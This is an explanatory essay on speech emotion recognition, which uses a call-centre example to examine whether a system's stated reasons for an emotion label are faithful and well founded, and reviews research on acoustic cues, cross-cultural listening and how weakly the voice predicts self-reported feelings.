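# When can we trust a model's reasons for inferring emotion from a voice?

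## How does a machine infer emotion from a voice, and what reasons can it give?

In speech emotion recognition, a program takes a few seconds of recorded speech and returns an emotion label, such as "angry", or a score, such as how excited the speaker sounds. Researchers have trained neural networks for the task since the late 1990s. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), which compares recent models across 35 collections of recordings, lists call-centre monitoring among the task's uses. Some newer systems also give a reason for the label in ordinary language.

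Suppose a call-centre worker tells a customer, "I'll check that again for you," and software on the line labels the sentence angry "because the voice is loud and high-pitched". To judge that reason, a supervisor reading it would need to know whose anger the label refers to, what the software measured, and where the words "loud and high-pitched" came from.

### Felt, intended and perceived emotion

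Felt emotion is what the speaker experiences, and researchers usually measure it by asking the speaker. Intended emotion is the emotion a speaker means to express or, in acted recordings, the one the actor was asked to express. Perceived emotion is the emotion listeners attribute to the recording.

All three can differ for the worker's sentence. Suppose the worker feels anxious, because the queue is long and a supervisor may be listening, but means to sound helpful. The customer, after twenty minutes on hold, hears irritation. The label "angry" is then roughly right about what this customer perceived, but wrong about what the worker felt and meant to convey. A different customer might have heard only haste. A system's target is whichever of the three it should predict, and for whom. Until someone states the target, we can't judge whether the label is correct, let alone the reason for it.

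Listeners often hear a different emotion from the one a speaker was asked to express. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,902 acted Italian clips, each judged by five listeners. A single judgement matched the requested emotion 66.4% of the time, and the most common judgement among the five matched it for 79.1% of clips. Because the speakers were acting, neither figure measures how well listeners recognised what the speakers felt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) notes that speakers' own reports of their emotions often differ from observers' labels, and that large datasets typically contain only the observers' labels.

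### What software can measure in a voice

An acoustic cue is a measurable property of the sound. The reason to expect cues to carry emotion is physiological. In *Vocal communication of emotion*, Scherer (2003) sets out the assumption that arousal changes the body in ways that affect breathing, the vibration of the vocal folds and articulation, and that these effects leave traces in the sound. He separates the speaker's state, the traces and the listener's conclusion because problems can arise at each stage. A state may leave no reliable trace, a phone line may degrade the trace, or the listener may apply a bad rule. Psychologists disagree about how far distinct emotions leave distinct traces.

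The most familiar cue is pitch, how high or low a voice sounds, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Loudness is an estimate of how strong the sound seems to a human ear. Software can approximate tempo by counting peaks of loudness, or separate voiced stretches, per second. Pitch, loudness and tempo make up much of prosody, which is the melody, rhythm and stress of speech as distinct from its words.

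Other cues concern the texture of the voice. Spectral balance is the division of energy between low and high frequencies. One common version compares the energy below 1,000 hertz with the energy between 1,000 and 5,000 hertz. A voice with more energy in the upper band sounds brighter or sharper. Jitter is the small irregularity in timing from one vocal-fold cycle to the next, and shimmer is the same kind of irregularity in strength. A lot of either tends to make a voice sound rough.

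Laboratories used to compute these cues in different ways, and some used thousands of them at once. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016), in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)*, proposed a small standard list. They chose cues that could plausibly track bodily changes in voice production, had worked in earlier studies and had some theoretical significance. The basic set condenses 18 properties, measured throughout the recording, into 62 numbers, such as the average loudness, the variability of pitch and the number of loudness peaks per second. The extended version, eGeMAPS, brings the total to 88 and remains a widely used baseline, according to *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026). Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026), in *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?*, group many of the 88 numbers under six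 headings: energy, pitch, brightness, dynamics (how quickly the sound changes), formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) and voice quality.

Whether any of these numbers counts as "high" or "loud" depends on what it is compared with. An average pitch of 200 hertz is ordinary for many women and high for most men. Tsangko and colleagues sort pitch into five bands from very low to very high, and for one dataset of adult speakers they set the bands separately for men and women. Eyben and colleagues rescaled every cue separately for each speaker in their main comparison of feature sets. The call-centre software must also compare the worker with something, whether the worker's own earlier calls, colleagues on the same shift, or strangers in the training data. That choice could change whether the voice counts as loud, and a microphone closer to the mouth would make the voice measure as louder.

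### Names and scales for emotion

Datasets mainly describe emotion as a category from a closed list or as a position on a few scales: valence runs from negative to positive, arousal (also called activation) from calm to excited, and dominance from powerless to in control. Annotators of MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech, chose among categories such as angry, happy, sad and neutral, and also rated each clip on seven-point scales. Listeners rating a German talk-show collection instead picked one of five small pictures for each scale.

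Researchers sometimes convert emotion categories into positions on scales of arousal and valence. For one set of acted German recordings, Eyben and colleagues placed anger, fear and happiness together at high arousal, and boredom, disgust, sadness and neutral speech at low arousal. In this scheme, anger and happiness differ only in valence. Scherer suggests that pitch, energy and speaking rate may mostly indicate arousal, while differences of valence may show up more in other properties of the voice. If so, "loud and high-pitched" is a better reason for "excited" than for "angry", and a delighted worker could fit the description just as well. Anger also doesn't have to be loud. Scherer separates hot anger, or explosive rage, from cold, controlled anger, and thinks that studies which mixed the two may have produced some of the field's inconsistent results.

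Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, argue for scales over categories. Their main evidence comes from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted English conversations. Three annotators decided each clip's category by majority vote, and separate ratings placed it on the scales. Clips labelled "happy" range widely in arousal and dominance. They concede that categories are easier to act on, for example in call-centre analytics, where a manager can write a rule for "angry" more easily than for a valence of 2.7.

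Annotators disagree whichever scheme they use. The usual statistics for annotator agreement, kappa and alpha, measure how far people labelling the same recordings agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance-level agreement. For example, two annotators might label ten clips as angry or calm and agree on eight. If each labels half the clips "angry", they would agree on about five by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If instead each labels only one clip "angry", and they pick different clips, they still agree on eight. But because both almost always answer "calm", they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa is about −0.11.

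Alpha extends the idea to larger panels. Giordano and colleagues report an alpha of 0.476 for the Italian recordings, which had five listeners per clip. It rose only to 0.501 when they dropped judgements flagged for poor audio. They also warn against treating agreement as truth. Even if every listener agreed on how the worker sounds, the supervisor could not be certain what the worker feels.

### From sound to label

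The oldest of the three designs in use today starts from measured features. Software cuts the recording into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long, computes the cues for each slice, and summarises them over the whole utterance. With eGeMAPS, the worker's sentence becomes a row of 88 numbers. The software rescales these to a common range and passes them to a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples which combinations of numbers go with which label. Eyben and colleagues used support-vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They tested each classifier on speakers absent from its training data, since otherwise it might score well by recognising the speakers instead of their emotions.

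Researchers usually score such systems by unweighted average recall, the standard measure since a public competition in 2009. This is the share of each emotion class that the system correctly identifies, averaged over the classes. If 90 of 100 sentences from the call centre are calm and 10 are angry, software that marks everything as calm is right 90% of the time. But its recall is 100% for calm and 0% for angry, so its unweighted average recall is 50%, the same as guessing. Software that correctly labels 81 of the calm sentences and 6 of the angry ones has lower accuracy, 87%, but higher unweighted average recall, 75%. It also marks 15 sentences as angry, 9 of which are calm. Unweighted average recall doesn't show what share of the sentences marked as angry are actually calm, which presumably matters to the workers who spoke them.

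On this measure, Eyben and colleagues' 88 features reached 79.7% for telling high arousal from low, averaged over five datasets, and 66.4% for telling positive valence from negative. A set of 6,373 features did about as well (78.0% and 67.2%). The gap between the two tasks fits Scherer's suggestion that the cues that are easy to measure mostly track arousal.

A more recent design replaces the list of cues with a self-supervised speech encoder, such as HuBERT, WavLM or wav2vec 2.0. The encoder is a large neural network that has learned from unlabelled speech, typically by predicting stretches of sound hidden from it during training. For each short slice of the recording, it produces a list of numbers, 1,024 in the versions that Giordano and colleagues used. In their simplest set-up, software averages these lists over the clip, and a small classifier reduces the 1,024 averages to 128 numbers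 and then to seven scores, one per emotion. The emotion with the highest score becomes the label. Engineers can train only the classifier or also adjust part of the encoder, as El-Tawil and colleagues did with the last three layers of WavLM.

Encoders have raised scores, but only modestly. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, retrained 43 audio models on the same data. On four emotions from MSP-Podcast, where guessing would give an unweighted average recall of 0.25, networks using eGeMAPS features reached 0.48 to 0.49. The large HuBERT encoder reached 0.57, and 0.62 after further tuning. The best model reached 0.65, helped by earlier training on the same collection's arousal, valence and dominance ratings. The encoder's output is harder to interpret, because none of its 1,024 numbers has a name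 like "loudness".

The third design is the audio language model, which takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. An audio encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these and a written instruction to generate a reply word by word. Both models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, pair the encoder of Whisper, a speech-transcription system, with a language model of about seven billion parameters. The instruction is to choose exactly one emotion from a list, with optional requests for a transcript, a description of cues such as pitch, loudness and pauses, and an explanation of how the words and cues together support the answer. The prescribed format puts the explanation before the label, and a separate script then extracts the label from the reply.

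The label can depend heavily on the instruction. Qwen2-Audio's scores with the best and worst of five instructions differed by more than 20 points on 11 of the 35 datasets, on a measure that weighs missed cases against false alarms. Neither model had extra training for these datasets, and both scored below conventionally trained systems wherever Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

### The reasons a system can give

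Feature scores suit systems built on measured cues. Each cue gets a score for how much it pushed the output towards or away from a label. For the worker's sentence, loudness might score +0.4, average pitch +0.3 and tempo −0.1.

A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of a recording that most affected a model's output. It usually lies over a spectrogram, an image of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. For the worker's sentence, it might highlight the word "again" and a band of high frequencies. These maps are common for neural networks that take in the sound itself, since there are no named cues to score.

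A written explanation, or rationale, consists of the reasons a model gives in words for its answer. Audio language models produce one on request.

Researchers can also look for reasons inside a model. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues checked whether a simple formula could recover known cues from the numbers inside speech encoders, and found average pitch much easier to recover than variation in pitch. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, recorded which internal units were active for each emotion in three audio language models, then set the most selective 0.5% to zero. With their two best selection methods, accuracy on the matching emotion fell by roughly 12 to 15 percentage points, while accuracy on the other emotions changed by less than 2 points on average. Switching off the same number of random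 units had almost no effect. Amplifying the selected units raised accuracy on the matching emotion by 2 to 3 points. A similar finding about the call-centre software would identify units that contribute to the answer "angry", but not necessarily anything a supervisor could hear.

The sentence on the supervisor's screen could have been produced in at least two of these ways. A system with measured features might have filled in a template with its two highest-scoring cues, in which case "loud" stands for a number that the software computed and passed to the classifier. An audio language model might instead have generated the whole sentence, and its design does not require it to measure loudness. The supervisor would read the same words either way. They are faithful if they name what produced the label, which depends on which system wrote them and how it works.

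## Does the voice reveal emotion, and what can listeners hear?

If the call-centre software did measure loudness and pitch and based its label "angry" on them, its reason would be faithful, but it could still be a bad reason. The supervisor also needs to know whether a loud, high-pitched voice is evidence of anger, and if so, whether it shows that the worker feels angry or only that they sound angry to a listener.

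Psychologists know much more about how listeners perceive emotion in a voice than about how speakers express it. *In the eye of the beholder?* (Scherer, Clark-Polner and Mortillaro, 2011) traces this to the field's standard experiment, in which observers see or hear an expression and name the emotion behind it. When observers do well, researchers often draw conclusions about expression, although the experiment only measured perception.

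### What the theories predict

Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions holds that a few emotions, such as anger, fear, sadness, disgust and happiness, are evolved responses, each with its own bodily changes. Patrik Juslin and Petri Laukka applied this idea to the voice. If the body prepares differently for a fight than for an escape, breathing and the vocal folds should change differently too, so anger and fear should have different acoustic patterns in every culture. In *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017) expect these distinct patterns mainly when the emotion is intense. They draw on Robert Plutchik's cone model, in which emotions grow more alike as they weaken. On this view, a mildly irritated worker might be hard to tell from a mildly bored one.

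Dimensional theorists such as James Russell think the voice may convey only arousal, or arousal and valence. A listener would then have to work out from the situation that an excited voice was an angry one.

Klaus Scherer's component-process theory predicts instead that the voice carries finer distinctions than the basic emotions. In this theory, an emotion develops as a person appraises an event, judging whether it is new, whether it blocks a goal, and whether they can cope with it. Each appraisal affects the body and therefore the voice. Two workers might both say they are angry but sound different because one feels in control of the call and the other doesn't. Culture can affect these appraisals, since people with different values may judge the same event differently.

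Lisa Feldman Barrett argues, in her theory of constructed emotion, that the brain constructs each instance of anger by using learned concepts to make sense of bodily sensations and the situation. She therefore rejects the search for a fixed pattern. One angry person shouts, another goes quiet and a third laughs, and averaging their voices would give an acoustic profile that might fit none of them. If Barrett is right, cues should vary with context and culture, and listeners should struggle when they have neither context nor a list of emotion words to choose from.

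Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner treat the number of emotions in the voice as an empirical question. They collect many expressions, have many people judge them, and use statistics to estimate how many separate dimensions it takes to describe the judgements. They expect far more than six kinds of emotion, with gradual transitions between them. In one such study, Cowen and colleagues related the acoustics of 2,519 speech samples, from 100 actors in five cultures, to 12 dimensions or categories. Much of the material in this research is performed. For *Mapping vocal emotion*, 56 untrained people in four countries imagined scenarios for a range of 30 emotions and made whatever non-speech sound seemed most appropriate. A map built from such sounds shows what people can convey on purpose, which may differ from what they reveal unintentionally.

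Alan Fridlund went further, suggesting that expressions may have little connection with feelings. The worker's sentence would fit this view, since a worker can use a helpful tone to manage a customer whatever the worker feels. In 2011 Scherer, Clark-Polner and Mortillaro objected that nobody had published evidence for Fridlund's view.

### The search for a sound of anger

Rainer Banse and Scherer's 1996 study set the pattern for later work. Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024), in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, describe it as a dramatic improvement on earlier methods. Twelve professional actors portrayed 14 emotions, and the researchers measured 29 acoustic features. Different combinations of features predicted which emotion listeners would recognise. Sadness went with a quiet, thin voice, and boredom with a low, quiet and slow one. Hot anger and desperation both went with a high,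 bright voice whose pitch fluctuated little, but desperate speech was also slow. For happiness, interest, disgust and cold anger, the statistical models fitted less well or the role of each feature was unclear. This is a problem for the call centre, where cold anger is presumably more common than hot anger.

Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues then reviewed the English-language literature that cited this study up to 2021, hoping to describe how each emotion sounds. They found too little agreement to do so, and they call the idea of an acoustic signature for every emotional state "illusory". Studies disagree partly because some researchers recorded single vowels while others recorded whole sentences, and because most summarised a recording with averages, which miss how pitch changes. Culture also contributes, since an analysis of more than 3,000 minutes of emotional speech found that the link between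 cues and intended emotions varied with the speaker's country and language.

Another source is the way researchers choose their recordings. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues note that many researchers ask a small panel to identify the emotion in each clip, then discard the clips the panel gets wrong. The remaining clips vary less than the full set, so any acoustic profile computed from them will look sharper than one computed from all the clips. Everyday speech includes expressions like the discarded ones.

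A loud, high-pitched voice can also express positive emotion. Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter (2020), in *Good vibrations*, reviewed 108 studies and found that happy voices are generally loud, with high and variable pitch. But "happy" is a broad label, and pitch tends to be highest in amusement, interest and relief, lower in contentment and pleasure, and lowest in admiration.

### The lens model

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, proposed the lens model, in which a person never observes the thing of interest directly and has to judge it from several uncertain cues. When researchers apply the model to the voice, the thing of interest is the speaker's emotion, and they can study speaker and listener together.

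The worker's anxiety may tighten the muscles used in speech and shorten the breath, which changes the sound of the voice. *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody* (2016) gives stress as an example of this first step. The customer then hears a voice that seems high, shaky or sharp, rather than measurements in hertz and decibels. Finally, the customer combines these impressions into a judgement, such as "irritated".

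Each cue therefore has one weight for how closely it tracks the speaker's state and another for how strongly it influences the listener. These weights can differ. For example, if workers spoke fast mainly when the queue was long, but customers took fast speech as a sign of irritation, speed would strongly influence customers while being almost no evidence of irritation.

Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015), in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*, estimated both sets of weights from 144 clips by German-speaking actors and 160 by French-speaking actors. The actors spoke nonsense sentences, so that listeners could not infer emotion from the words, and portrayed high- and low-arousal versions of anger, fear, happiness and sadness. They prepared by recalling their own emotional experiences, but what they felt while recording is unknown, so the speaker's side of this model represents intended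 emotion.

The analysis rests on two regressions with the same eight acoustic cues, which covered pitch, loudness, timing and spectral balance. The first predicts which emotion the actor intended, and the second predicts which emotion listeners perceived. An equation then splits the correlation between intended and perceived emotion, r, into two parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

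Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the intended emotion, and Rₛ measures how well they predict the perceived one. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and it is close to 1 when listeners weigh the cues the way actors use them. The second part of the equation covers what the eight cues don't capture, and C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions.

For anger in the French-language recordings, r was 0.843, which means that listeners understood the actors very well. Rₑ was 0.501, Rₛ was 0.652 and G was 0.949. Their product is 0.31, about 37% of r, so the measured cues account for about 37% of the successful communication. In the German recordings they account for 58%. For happiness, the shares were 27% in the French-language recordings and 4% in the German ones, and for arousal they were 97% and 91%. The eight cues therefore account for nearly all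 of the successful communication of arousal, but much less of the communication of particular emotions.

G was above 0.8 in every case except happiness in the German recordings, where it was 0.304. Bänziger and colleagues take the high values as support for the idea that expression and perception mirror each other. But actors try to be understood, and if they and their listeners share a stereotype of the angry voice, the two groups' weights will match whether or not angry people really sound like that.

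Bänziger and colleagues also pooled the 304 clips and added a middle step, listeners' ratings of how loud, high, rough or unsteady each voice sounded. Listeners tended to hear anger in voices that seemed loud, steady and rough. How high the voice seemed made no significant difference once the other ratings were included. In the actors' voices, pitch level rose with arousal and with fear, but not with anger once arousal was taken into account. So of the two cues on the supervisor's screen, loudness has some support as a reason people would hear anger, while high pitch mostly indicates arousal.

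Roughness is harder for software to use. The acoustic measures explained 92% of the variation in perceived loudness but only 8% in perceived roughness. They did not include jitter and shimmer, which might have helped. But a system without a good measure of roughness can't give roughness as a reason, however much it matters to human listeners.

### Listeners in other countries

The best-known cross-cultural study of emotional speech is *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures* (Scherer, Banse and Wallbott, 2001). Four German radio actors spoke two nonsense sentences made from syllables of six European languages. They acted out scenarios of joy, sadness, fear, anger and disgust, and also read the sentences neutrally, which produced 88 recordings. Twenty-nine German students rated these, and the researchers kept the 30 that conveyed the intended emotion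 most clearly. They dropped disgust because the students so often confused it with anger and sadness.

Then 428 students in nine countries heard the 30 clips and chose among anger, fear, joy, sadness and neutral. On average, they matched the intended emotion 66% of the time, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 74% in Germany to 52% in Indonesia. Anger was the easiest to recognise, at 76%, and joy the hardest, at 42%. Listeners in different countries also made similar mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.85 between the error patterns of any two countries.

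Critics of such tests argue that a short list of answers lets people succeed by elimination. Scherer, Banse and Wallbott reply that joy was the only positive option, so elimination should have made it the easiest to recognise. This is a fair answer to the charge that listeners only separated positive from negative emotions, but listeners could still have used arousal to narrow the choices. A listener who could hear only whether a voice was excited would guess among anger, fear and joy if it was, and between sadness and neutral if it wasn't. If all the clips fitted this pattern, the listener would be right a third of the time for the first three answers and half the time for the other two. That averages 40%, twice the usual chance level of 20%. The German score is well above 40%. The Indonesian score is also above 40%, but by much less than the comparison with 20% suggests.

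Recognition varied a lot from clip to clip. Across the nine countries, listeners recognised one angry clip 94% of the time and another only 42% of the time. One male actor's neutral reading, spoken in an ordinary voice, sounded angry to 31% of them.

Accuracy tended to fall as the listeners' language became less like German, even though the sentences were nonsense. Laukka and Elfenbein found a similar pattern in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2021), a meta-analysis of 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised many emotions in voices from other cultures better than chance. They did better still with voices from their own culture, and this in-group advantage grew with the cultural distance between speaker and listener. Laukka and Elfenbein discuss the results in terms of dialect theory, which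 holds that cultures express emotion in broadly the same way, with some local differences.

A study with speakers from only one culture can't separate a cultural accent in how emotion is expressed from the actors' skill or the listeners' attention. *When Speech Becomes Emotional*, a Leiden University thesis, tested Dutch and Korean listeners with both Dutch and Korean speakers. Dutch listeners scored 0.47 with Dutch speakers and 0.38 with Korean ones, while Korean listeners scored 0.43 with Korean speakers and 0.36 with Dutch ones. Since each group did better with its own speakers, neither clearer acting by one group of speakers nor better listening by one group of listeners can explain the whole pattern. Software trained on one population's voices, with labels from that population's listeners, may well learn the local accent along with whatever is universal.

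Most of these listeners were students who had grown up with films and recorded voices. Researchers have also tested the Himba, a herding people of northwestern Namibia with much less exposure to Western media. In 2010 Disa Sauter, Ekman and colleagues reported that Himba and English listeners could recognise emotions in each other's laughs, cries and other non-speech sounds. Listeners heard a short story about an emotional event and then picked which of two sounds matched it. *Positive Emotions*, a textbook chapter, reproduces the results for listeners who heard voices from their own culture. English listeners scored higher in most categories, and Himba scores were noticeably lower for fear and sadness. An unfamiliar accent can't explain that gap, since the Himba were listening to other Himba, but an unfamiliar kind of task might.

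Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues challenged the conclusion in 2014. When they asked Himba listeners to describe Western vocal sounds in their own words, the listeners mostly did not use the expected emotion terms. Their answers followed valence and, to a lesser extent, arousal. In a second task, the listeners chose which of two sounds matched an emotion story, and they beat chance only when the sounds differed in valence. Sauter and colleagues replied that the Himba listeners in their own study had also succeeded when the two sounds had the same valence.

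Part of this dispute is about method, and more data of the same kind won't settle it. A story about grief gives the listener the concept of grief, which in Barrett's theory is a large part of what perceiving an emotion requires. Ekman's side holds that the story only explains the question. Both sides accept that the voice conveys valence, not just arousal.

Neither side tested speech. *Speak or shout?* (2026) separates non-speech vocalisations, such as laughter and shouts, from prosody, where a speaker has to fit the emotion around the words. Some researchers think that people resort to vocalisations because listeners detect emotion in them faster and more accurately. Even if listeners correctly identified the emotion in every scream and sob, the supervisor would learn little about the emotion in a spoken sentence such as "I'll check that again for you".

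Scherer, Banse and Wallbott recorded speakers from a single culture, so they accept that their results can't show that people everywhere express emotion in the same way. Ten years later, Scherer, Clark-Polner and Mortillaro found compelling evidence that people recognise emotions across cultures, but too little data for firm conclusions about how people in different cultures express them.

### Posed and spontaneous speech

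If actors exaggerate or follow theatrical conventions, recordings of them are a poor guide to ordinary voices. To test this, Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger assembled 1,877 single-sentence clips from 23 datasets in five languages. They regard the distinction between posed and spontaneous speech as a matter of degree, because everyday speech usually contains some of each. A call-centre worker's speech, for example, can be partly posed and partly spontaneous.

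The posed clips were more intense on average, so the researchers matched posed and spontaneous clips for intensity before comparing them. In the first experiment, 32 listeners rated how genuine the emotion in 117 clips sounded, from 0 to 4. Spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and posed clips 2.66, so listeners could hear some difference that intensity could not explain.

The second study looked for that difference in the sound, using 13 acoustic cues in 428 clips. The same emotion changed a cue differently in posed and spontaneous speech for 5 of the 13 cues at low intensity, and for 3 at medium intensity. At low intensity, for example, pitch ranged more widely in happy speech when it was posed, and angry speech was faster when it was spontaneous. Most cues changed similarly in both kinds of speech, which is moderately good news for people who build systems from acted data. The comparison left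 out high-intensity clips because there were too few.

In the third study, 17 listeners chose among eight emotions and "other" for each of 60 spontaneous clips. For high-intensity clips, an average of 72% of listeners chose the most popular answer. The share fell to 58% at medium intensity and 46% at low intensity, and kappa fell from 0.43 to 0.33 to 0.17. Juslin and colleagues compare the 72% with a chance level of 11%, one answer in nine. That baseline is too low, because they counted whichever answer was most popular. If all 17 listeners had picked at random, about four of them, or nearly a quarter, would still have chosen the most popular answer. The 72% is still far above that level, but the 46% is only about double it.

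These results fit Plutchik's cone and count against the claim that only actors produce recognisable emotions. They also suggest that listeners recognise emotion least well in the most common kind of speech. Clips in the whole collection averaged 1.38 in intensity on a scale from 0 to 4, and the researchers set aside 781 of them as essentially unemotional before choosing material for the listening experiments.

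Recognition depends on more than intensity. In *Posed and spontaneous nonverbal vocalizations of positive emotions*, Kamiloğlu and Sauter had 201 listeners judge laughs, sighs and similar sounds for 14 positive emotions. Listeners recognised all of the emotions better than chance except being moved. Whether posed or spontaneous sounds were easier to recognise depended on the emotion.

### From recognised performances to felt emotion

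Listeners recognise emotions from voices well above chance, but the studies of actors don't establish that voices reveal what people feel. They show that a speaker who intends to convey anger can usually do so. They don't test people who are trying to hide anger, or who sound angry without being so. The third study by Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger used spontaneous speech, but it doesn't establish that voices reveal feelings either. For many of the clips, nobody knew which emotion the speaker was expressing, so they could not score accuracy. They measured agreement among listeners instead, which concerns perceived emotion.

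Another problem is that these experiments measure how often listeners name the intended emotion. A supervisor who has only the label needs to know how often it is right, which depends on how common anger is. The German listeners in the nine-country study recognised 79% of angry clips and called 5% of neutral clips angry. If they monitored 1,000 sentences from the call centre, 20 angry and 980 neutral, they would correctly flag about 16 as angry and wrongly flag 49, so three out of four flagged sentences would be neutral. At the Indonesian listeners' rates, 64% and 13%, about nine out of ten would be neutral. These estimates assume that the workers express emotion as clearly as radio actors whose best recordings a panel selected.

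The best reply comes from *Spontaneous vocal expressions from everyday life convey discrete emotions to listeners* (Juslin, Laukka and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recorded 384 clips outside the laboratory and had both the speakers and untrained listeners rate the emotions in them. Speakers and listeners agreed five times as often as expected by chance, and more often when the emotion was intense. Different emotions also had different patterns of cues. Juslin and colleagues conclude that most everyday expressions reflect what the speaker feels.

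This is real evidence about felt emotion, and it makes the strongest form of Fridlund's position hard to defend. But it doesn't make any single judgement reliable. If chance were one in ten, for example, listeners performing at five times chance would still misjudge half the clips. Intensity was also moderate or high in 73% of these clips, whereas the worker on the phone is paid to keep it down. A monitoring system is therefore likely to process many low-intensity voices, which listeners read least well.

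The speakers also reported mixed emotions in 41% of the clips. Listeners seldom noticed the mixture and typically heard only one of the two emotions. If the worker is both anxious and irritated, a customer may hear only the irritation, and software trained on customers' judgments may detect only that too. The label "angry" would then be partly right, but if the anxiety came first, a supervisor who acted on the label would be addressing the wrong emotion.

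## Can a speaker's own reported feelings be predicted from their voice?

Juslin, Laukka and colleagues relied on human listeners to judge their clips of everyday speech. The obvious way to test software that infers felt emotion is to compare its output with what speakers say they feel. Several research groups have done this, mostly with smartphones.

### Pairing a recording with a feeling

Most of these studies use experience sampling, in which a phone prompts volunteers several times a day to rate how they feel at that moment and then record some speech. Researchers train a model on the recordings and ratings of some volunteers, then have it predict other volunteers' ratings from their recordings. The score is normally a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the recordings in the same order as the speakers' ratings and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

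*Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) used this design with introductory psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin. Three times a day for three weeks, the students rated "I am feeling content" and "I am feeling sad" from 0 to 3, and their energy level, as a proxy for arousal, from 0 to 4. They then described aloud their situation, thoughts and feelings. The researchers dropped recordings with fewer than 10 words, less than 5 seconds of speech or more than one speaker, which left 12,285 recordings from 934 people, averaging 25 seconds. A recording of only "I'll check that again for you", which has six words, would have been dropped.

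The researchers then gave a linear model different descriptions of the same recordings. These were its correlations with the ratings of people it had not encountered in training:

| Information given to the model | Contentment | Sadness | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 prosodic measures (eGeMAPS) | 0.15 | none | 0.11 |
| Word counts in 99 categories | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Transcript, summarised by a text encoder | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
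| Sound, summarised by a speech encoder | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| All of the above | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The standard prosodic measures did worst throughout. For sadness, the model that used them predicted almost the same value for everyone, so there was no correlation to compute. For contentment, their score ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 across repeated splits of the data, while the transcript's ranged from 0.28 to 0.40. Adding everything else to the transcript raised its scores by only 0.01 to 0.03.

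The words helped predict speakers' reported feelings even when speakers did not name those feelings. Replacing terms such as "happy" and "angry" with a neutral placeholder lowered the text encoder's correlations by only 0.02 to 0.04. Some of the useful words were mundane, such as mentions of being tired or ill, which predicted low energy.

### What a correlation of 0.15 says about one person

With a correlation of 0.15, the prosodic measures explain roughly 2% of the variation in contentment (0.15² ≈ 0.02). Someone who guessed the average contentment rating for every student would typically be off by 0.86, the standard deviation of the ratings. Using the voice would reduce that error to about 0.85 (0.86 × √(1 − 0.15²)), and using the words would reduce it to about 0.80.

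If we assume for simplicity that ratings and predictions follow bell curves, a model with a correlation of 0.15 would pick the more contented of two strangers from their recordings about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and about 62% for a model that used the words. If a supervisor wanted to find the least contented 100 of 1,000 workers and picked the 100 with the lowest scores, about 15 of the picks would be correct, compared with 10 if the supervisor had picked at random and about 25 if the model had used the words. The supervisor might talk to the other 85 about their mood unnecessarily.

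Even this result may overstate how well a voice predicts reported feelings. Koch's doctoral dissertation, an earlier analysis of recordings from the same Texas project, also reports R², the share of squared error that a model removes compared with always guessing the average. Prosodic models with correlations of 0.14 for contentment and 0.12 for arousal had R² values of 0.01 and 0, and neither was significantly better than guessing. A model with a correlation of this size could still help a researcher compare averages over thousands of recordings, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction, but it is almost no help in judging how one worker felt on one call.

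### The same test with other speakers

In *Collecting Prosody in the Wild*, Koch, Bemmann and colleagues (2026) had German adults read set sentences from their phone screens, so the speakers did not choose their own words. The sentences were cheerful ("My team won yesterday"), bleak ("Nobody is interested in my life") or neutral. The phone computed the acoustic measures, deleted the sound and sent only the numbers to the researchers. With 9,877 recordings from 560 people, predictions from the eGeMAPS acoustic measures correlated at 0.12 with reported arousal and 0.02 with reported valence. Correlations using a set of 6,373 measures were only slightly higher, at 0.13 and 0.03.

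These speakers, who averaged 42 years old, came from a panel recruited to resemble the German population aged 18 to 65. The weak result in Texas, where the speakers' average age was under 19, is therefore unlikely to be specific to students. Neither sample provides much evidence about older people or cultures outside Europe and North America.

Koch's preprint, *Semantic content outperforms speech prosody in predicting affective experience in naturalistic settings*, reports similar median correlations for 25,403 recordings, 0.17 for prosody and 0.33 for content. Its two field studies and the dissertation draw on the same German and Texan data collections as the 2026 papers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. It does suggest that the result holds across different choices about which recordings to keep and how to process them.

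*(Not) Hearing Happiness* (Weidman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) provides independent evidence. Its three studies, with 20,197 observations, used three kinds of machine learning and two sets of acoustic features to try to predict when a person was happier or less happy than usual. The predictions were barely better than chance. Human coders did no better, which makes it less likely that the software was missing something obvious. The recordings also included background sound, which may have obscured any emotional cues in the voices.

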